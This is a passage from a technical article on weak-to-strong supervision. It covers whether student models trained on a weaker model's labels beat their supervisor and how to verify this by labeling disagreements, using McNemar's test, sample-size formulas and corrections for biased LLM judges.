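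Similarity can distort scores even when the judge evaluates free-text answers. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, whether answers from up to 39 other models were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

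*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined forecasts instead of quiz answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed this average.

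That figure exaggerates how alike the models are. Both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, so they rise and fall together even if the forecasts are unrelated. A forecaster who always says 50% and another who always says 30% would have perfectly correlated errors. The correlation is still consistent with the other evidence that separately developed models share mistakes, but it can't be converted into a value of κ or used in the formulas for a student's accuracy.

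### A verdict on each assumption

The table applies each assumption to the averages from Goel and colleagues, using a supervisor accuracy of 79.2% and a disagreement rate of 12.5%, which is near the middle of the estimated range. The students' measured accuracy was 82.5%.

| Assumption | Student accuracy it implies | Verdict for students trained on a weaker model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% to 92% | not applicable |
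| Nested errors | 92% | refuted |
| New errors are less than half of disagreements | above 79.2% | supported on average |
| Independent errors | impossible value | refuted, except for random label noise |
| Positive dependence | 67% to 92% | supported on average |
| Student repeats at least half of the supervisor's errors | 67% to 87.5% | supported on average |
| Student corrects at least half of the supervisor's errors | 87.5% to 92% | refuted on average, true in a few settings |
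| κ is the same as on another task | depends on κ | untested, and doubtful |
| Differing errors are rare (three or more labels) | not applicable | untested |

Positive dependence and the assumption that the student repeats at least half of its supervisor's mistakes both fit the measurements well, but neither can ever show that a student is better than its supervisor. Nested errors, independent errors and the assumption that the student corrects at least half of those mistakes can show this, but all three fail on average. The yes/no counterpart of the misfit guarantee fails along with nested errors.

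The remaining assumption is that new errors make up less than half of the disagreements. On yes/no items, this means that the student is more accurate than the supervisor. The evidence for it is that students have usually been more accurate when researchers scored them. Burns and colleagues found this in nearly all their settings, and Goel and colleagues found it on each of their 15 tasks when they averaged over the 12 pairs.

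These past results on other tasks give a developer who trains a similar student on a similar task good reason to expect the student to outperform its supervisor. The disagreement rate adds little to that expectation beyond limiting how large the improvement can be.

### Would the results hold for students that people cannot check?

In both sets of experiments, small language models stood in for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why students may do worse when the supervisors are human and the students are more capable than any person. They expect both problems to make today's results too optimistic.

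Future models may find human supervisors easy to imitate. Pretraining on human writing teaches a model what people say, including when they are wrong, but it doesn't teach a model to predict the mistakes of a smaller language model. So the difficulty larger students had in copying their supervisors' mistakes may disappear when the supervisors are human.

To test an extreme case, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every question. The student's improvement over the supervisor almost vanished. The average performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

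A student that copied everything would be easy to recognise because it would almost never disagree with its supervisor. Partial copying is harder to detect. If the students in Goel and colleagues' study had corrected their supervisors' errors on 5.2% of items instead of 8.5%, while still making new errors on 5.2%, they would have been no more accurate than their supervisors. They would still have disagreed with them on more than 10% of items, which would not look like copying.

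There is slight evidence that human and model errors already overlap. Spiro sorted the forecasting questions by topic and compared the models' average bias on each topic with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. The correlation was 0.87, but it was based on five topics and wasn't quite statistically significant. After ChatGPT's release the correlation was −0.28, on even fewer questions. The human figures are also the pooled forecasts of a community that was more accurate than any of the three models, so they are weak evidence about an individual supervisor who knows less than the student.

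The second problem is that today's strong models saw human-level answers during pretraining, almost certainly including correct answers to science questions like those in SciQ. A weak supervisor may therefore only need to bring out knowledge the student already has from that text. Nobody will have written down correct answers to questions that no person can answer, so a student would have to work them out from other knowledge. Burns and colleagues suspect that this kind of knowledge is harder to bring out with imperfect labels. If so, the student would correct fewer of its supervisor's mistakes but could still make just as many new errors through chance or misunderstanding.

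They tested this second worry with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right on 56.6% of the test pictures. A student built on the smaller of two image models was right on 60.7% after learning from AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after learning from true labels. For a student built on the larger model, the figures were 64.2% and 74.9%. So students can outperform their supervisor on a task even if they never saw the answers in pretraining, although the more capable student fell further short of the accuracy it reached with true labels. The pictures showed ordinary things that people can recognise, and the supervisor was again a machine.

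## Which true labels would settle the comparison, and how many?

Measurements on other students can show that a new student is probably more accurate than its supervisor. To find out whether it is, a developer needs some true labels, but only for items where the two disagree, because the items they agree on add the same amount to both scores.

Suppose the supervisor and student disagree on 150 of 1,000 yes/no items. An expert who labels those 150 will know which of the two is more accurate on the whole collection, and can stop early once either has been right on 76. The expert doesn't need to label the other 850 items or know the supervisor's accuracy, a.

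### McNemar's test

Usually the developer wants to know whether the student or the supervisor is more accurate on items of this kind in general, so the labeled disagreements are only a sample. Quinn McNemar published the standard test for this comparison in 1947. Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) describes the usual layout, a two-by-two table that sorts items by whether each classifier was right or wrong. The test uses only the two cells where exactly one classifier was right, which here contain the student's corrections and its new errors.

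If the student and supervisor are equally accurate, each of these items is as likely to be a correction as a new error, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(corrections − new errors)² / (corrections + new errors)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 93 corrections and 62 new errors, it is 31²/155, or 6.2. For fewer than about 25 such items, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

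*A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* used the test to compare its system, SAFE–AI, with a language model working alone. In detecting delays, SAFE–AI was right on 34 cases that the language model missed, and the language model was right on none that SAFE–AI missed. When SAFE–AI was compared with a second baseline, there were no cases that only one system got right, so the test had no cases to use, however many both systems got right.

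With three or more possible labels, the supervisor and student can disagree and both be wrong. The test ignores these cases, so having the expert label them doesn't help show which of the two is more accurate. If both are wrong on half of their disagreements, the expert has to label about twice as many disagreements to get the same number of usable cases.

### How many disagreements need labels

The number of labels needed to show that a student is better than a yes/no supervisor depends on how far q, its share of correct answers among the disagreements, is above one half. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the usual approximation is

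n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5))²

If q is 0.6, this gives about 152 disagreements, or roughly 155 after allowing for counts being whole numbers. At a disagreement rate of 15%, an expert would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen items to find that many. The table gives rounded figures for other values of q when the supervisor is 80% accurate.

| Student's share of correct answers on disagreements (q) | Student accuracy | Disagreements to label | Items to label if chosen at random |
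|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 81.5% | 620 | 4,100 |
| 60% | 83% | 155 | 1,000 |
| 65% | 84.5% | 70 | 450 |
| 70% | 86% | 40 | 250 |

The students that Goel and colleagues trained were right on roughly 62% to 65% of disagreements on average. For a student like these, 70 to 105 labels would usually be enough.

The number of disagreements to label is the same at any disagreement rate, but labeling items at random takes more labels when disagreements are rarer. If the student disagreed on only 5% of items, a random sample would need about 3,100 labels to include 155 disagreements. Random labeling does have the advantage of measuring both accuracies directly.

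### From q to the student's accuracy

When a is known, substituting the limits of a confidence interval for q into s = a + d(2q − 1) gives a confidence interval for the student's accuracy, s. This interval is 2d times as wide as the one for q.

Suppose the student is right on 93 of 155 labeled disagreements, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval for that share, q, is 52.3% to 67.7%. If the supervisor's accuracy a is 80% and the disagreement rate d is 15%, the interval for the student's accuracy s is 80.7% to 85.3%. Without any labels, s could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. Scoring the student on 155 random items would give an interval about 12 points wide instead of less than 5.

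If the supervisor's accuracy a comes from an audit of 400 items, the interval for the student's accuracy s widens to about 78% to 88%, and most of that width comes from the audit. The student's lead does not depend on a, so it is still between 0.7 and 5.3 points.

### An application to heart monitors

*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) applies this idea to neural networks that screen alerts from implanted heart monitors. The monitors report possible episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a network removes false alarms before a clinician sees them. The researchers, who work for the device maker Medtronic, wanted to know whether a new network was better than the old one.

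Their method estimates sensitivity and specificity separately. On episodes where the two networks agree, both detect the same number of true cases. The new network's sensitivity is therefore the old one's plus a correction:

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + (true cases only the new one detects − true cases only the old one detects) / all true cases

The formula for specificity has the same form. Both formulas require the old network's sensitivity, its specificity and the share of episodes that are true cases. An earlier study estimated these at 98.8%, 72.7% and 61.5%, respectively.

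Musgrove and colleagues had experts label only the 307 of 4,302 new episodes on which the networks disagreed, which saved 93% of the labeling work. They estimated the new network's sensitivity at 99.1% and its specificity at 87.5%. These figures imply that the new network was right on roughly 280 of the 307 disagreements. They then had experts label all 1,372 episodes in a separate set from other patients, where the new network's sensitivity was again 99.1% and its specificity was 88.9%.

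The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the method had assumed a specificity of 72.7% for the old network, which scored 81.4% in the fully labeled set (confidence interval 78.2% to 84.3%). The improvement in specificity was therefore 14.8 points using the assumed figure and 7.5 points in the fully labeled set. The patients were different, so the old network may really have done worse on the set where the method was applied. But if the assumed figure was too low, the estimate for the new network was too low by the same amount. The conclusion that the new network is better does not depend on the assumed figure.

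In simulations, the confidence intervals became unreliable when the true share of atrial fibrillation was higher than assumed. Musgrove and colleagues did not test the effect of assuming the wrong sensitivity or specificity.

### Measures that also depend on agreed items

Kuboyama ran 108 comparisons of four or eight classifiers on nine datasets. In each comparison, he revealed the true label of every item on which at least two classifiers disagreed, about 21% of items on average. These labels were enough to identify the most accurate classifier in all 108 comparisons, as is mathematically guaranteed.

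Labeling the disagreements never settled which classifier was best by a second measure, which penalizes an error more if the classifier was confident. This measure suits a classifier that answers the items it is surest about and leaves the rest to a person. Suppose two classifiers answer "no" to the same two items, but the first is surer about item 1 and the second about item 2. If only item 1 is really a "yes", the second classifier is better by this measure, although both have the same accuracy and never disagree. After labeling all the disagreements, Kuboyama still needed labels for another 41% to 42% of the collection, all items the classifiers agreed on, to prove which was best by this measure.

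A ranking by F1 score, which ignores correct negative answers, can also depend on agreed items. In the ten-item example by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, four items are truly positive and the two classifiers disagree on three. The first classifier calls all three positive and the second calls them negative, but only one is truly positive. The classifiers agree on the other seven items, calling three positive and four negative, so the other three true positives are among these seven.

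| Where the other three true positives are | First classifier's F1 | Second classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the items both call negative | 1/5 | 0 |
| Among the items both call positive | 4/5 | 6/7 |

The second classifier is more accurate by one item in both cases, but its F1 score is higher only in the second.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found the same problem when they examined 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches of 500 items. In the data reserved for their main analysis, labeling all the disagreements left about a fifth of rankings open, meaning that either classifier could still lead by 0.01 or more. Knowing the number of true positives halved that share. With their best labeling order, settling the ranking exactly took an average of 121 labels per batch, compared with about 55 for the disagreements alone. A developer who wants to compare a student and supervisor by F1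 should therefore plan to label some items on which they agree, unless both give the same number of positive answers, in which case labels for the disagreements also settle the F1 ranking.

### Replacing the true label with a fallible judge

If true labels are too expensive, the developer might ask a third party, such as another language model, to decide each disagreement. Suppose this judge is right with probability r, whichever side is correct. It sides with the student when the student is right and the judge is too, or when the supervisor is right and the judge is wrong. The rate at which it sides with the student is therefore

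v = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

and solving for q gives

q = (v + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

This is the earlier formula for the share of patients who are sick, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to r. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the general version, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to language models that judge answers.

If a judge is right 80% of the time and sides with the student on 56% of disagreements, then q is 0.36/0.60, or 60%. As long as r is above one half, the judge's mistakes move v towards one half but never past it, so v is above one half exactly when q is. The developer can therefore rank the student and supervisor without knowing r exactly. *Binary Classifier Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Fedorchuk and Lamiroy, 2017) similarly ranks two classifiers with a generalised McNemar's test that requires only a reference classifier that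 is better than random.

The developer needs more verdicts because v is closer to one half than q is. If q is 60%, a judge that is right 90% of the time would have to decide about 240 disagreements instead of 155. A judge that is right 80% of the time would have to decide about 430, and one that is right 60% of the time about 3,900. Even 3,900 verdicts may be cheap if the judge is a program.

### A judge that shares one side's errors

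The formula fails if the judge is more reliable when one side is correct. Let r₁ be the probability that the judge is right when the student is right, and r₀ the probability when the supervisor is right. Then v = qr₁ + (1 − q)(1 − r₀). Provided r₁ and r₀ add up to more than 1, the student is more accurate than the supervisor exactly when

v > (1 + r₁ − r₀) / 2

Suppose the judge learned from much the same data as the student and tends to make the same mistakes. It picks the student's answer 95% of the time when the student is right, but picks the supervisor's only 55% of the time when the supervisor is right. If the student is right on 40% of disagreements, the judge picks the student's answer on 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.45, or 65%, of them. A developer who tested this judge on an even mix of the two cases would measure its accuracy as 75% and calculate q as 0.40/0.50, or 80%. With a = 80% and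 d = 15%, the developer would estimate the student's accuracy as 89% instead of the true 77%. This judge picks the student's answer on more than half of disagreements unless the student is wrong on at least 90% of them.

A judge can also share the supervisor's errors, for example if both learned the same human misconceptions. It would then hide a real improvement. If the supervisor itself is the judge, v is zero whatever the student's accuracy.

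Experiments have shown that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, so r₁ and r₀ will often differ. In the earlier example, where v is 56%, the two need to differ by only 12 points for the student to be no better than the supervisor. More verdicts from the same judge would make v more precise but would not show whether r₁ and r₀ differ.

In a real example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two judges graded answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those grades with a single pair of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting with separate error rates for each model gave an interval of more than 100 points, because the judge could barely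 tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The second judge was itself a Gemma model and also ranked Qwen higher, so we can't predict which model a judge will favour just from knowing that it shares a developer with one of them. These judges graded answers one at a time, but the same difficulty arises when a judge chooses between two.

### Measuring the judge's error rates

A developer can estimate r₁ and r₀ by having people label some of the disagreements the judge has decided. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this kind of calibration to certify that a language model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. To apply their method here, we can count a disagreement as a failure if the supervisor is right, and set the limit at one half:

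1. Have people label a small random sample of disagreements, and use it to estimate r₁ and r₀.
2. Calculate (1 + r₁ − r₀)/2, the rate at which the judge would side with the student if the two were equally accurate.
3. Run the judge on many more disagreements, and certify the student only if v exceeds that rate by a margin that covers the sampling error in v, r₁ and r₀.

The margin can be large. Suppose people label 100 disagreements, half of which the student got right, and the judge is right on 80% of each half. Even with unlimited verdicts, v would have to be above 56.6%, which corresponds to a q of about 61%. If the developer instead tested the student directly on the 100 human labels, a q of a little over 58% would be enough.

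Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the judge is worth using. The condition implies that if a student is right on 60% of disagreements, an even-handed judge must be right on more than about 86% of them. They also prove that their test is always less powerful than one that uses the judge's exact error rates. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies, no practical method matched the test that uses exact error rates.

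Sometimes a developer knows the judge's error rates only to within a range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within set bounds. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when items were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. But the estimate is biased if the bounds exclude the true error rates.

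### Disagreements that nobody can label

All of these methods need true labels for a random sample of disagreements. If experts can settle only some of the sample, leaving out the rest amounts to assuming that the student does equally well on the disagreements they can settle and the ones they can't.

Without that assumption, the student could be right on all of the unsettled disagreements or none of them. Suppose experts can settle 70% of disagreements, and the student is right on 65% of those. It is then right on between 45.5% and 75.5% of all disagreements, so with a = 80% and d = 15% its accuracy is between 78.7% and 87.7%. The experts' labels would prove the student more accurate than its supervisor only if it were right on more than 71.4% of the disagreements they can settle. If experts can settle only half of the disagreements or fewer, no result would prove this.

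The unsettled cases are unlikely to resemble the others. Musgrove and colleagues note that difficult cases are often the most useful for telling two good models apart, and that people make more labeling errors when they are tired. Having only a few hundred disagreements to label helps with fatigue because experts can spend longer on each, but extra time doesn't help if no expert could find the answer.

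If a student knows more than any person, the disagreements that experts cannot settle may include both its most convincing mistakes and its most important corrections, such as finding a flaw in a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow. A judge could rule on these cases, but the developer would have measured r₁ and r₀ only on disagreements that people could label.
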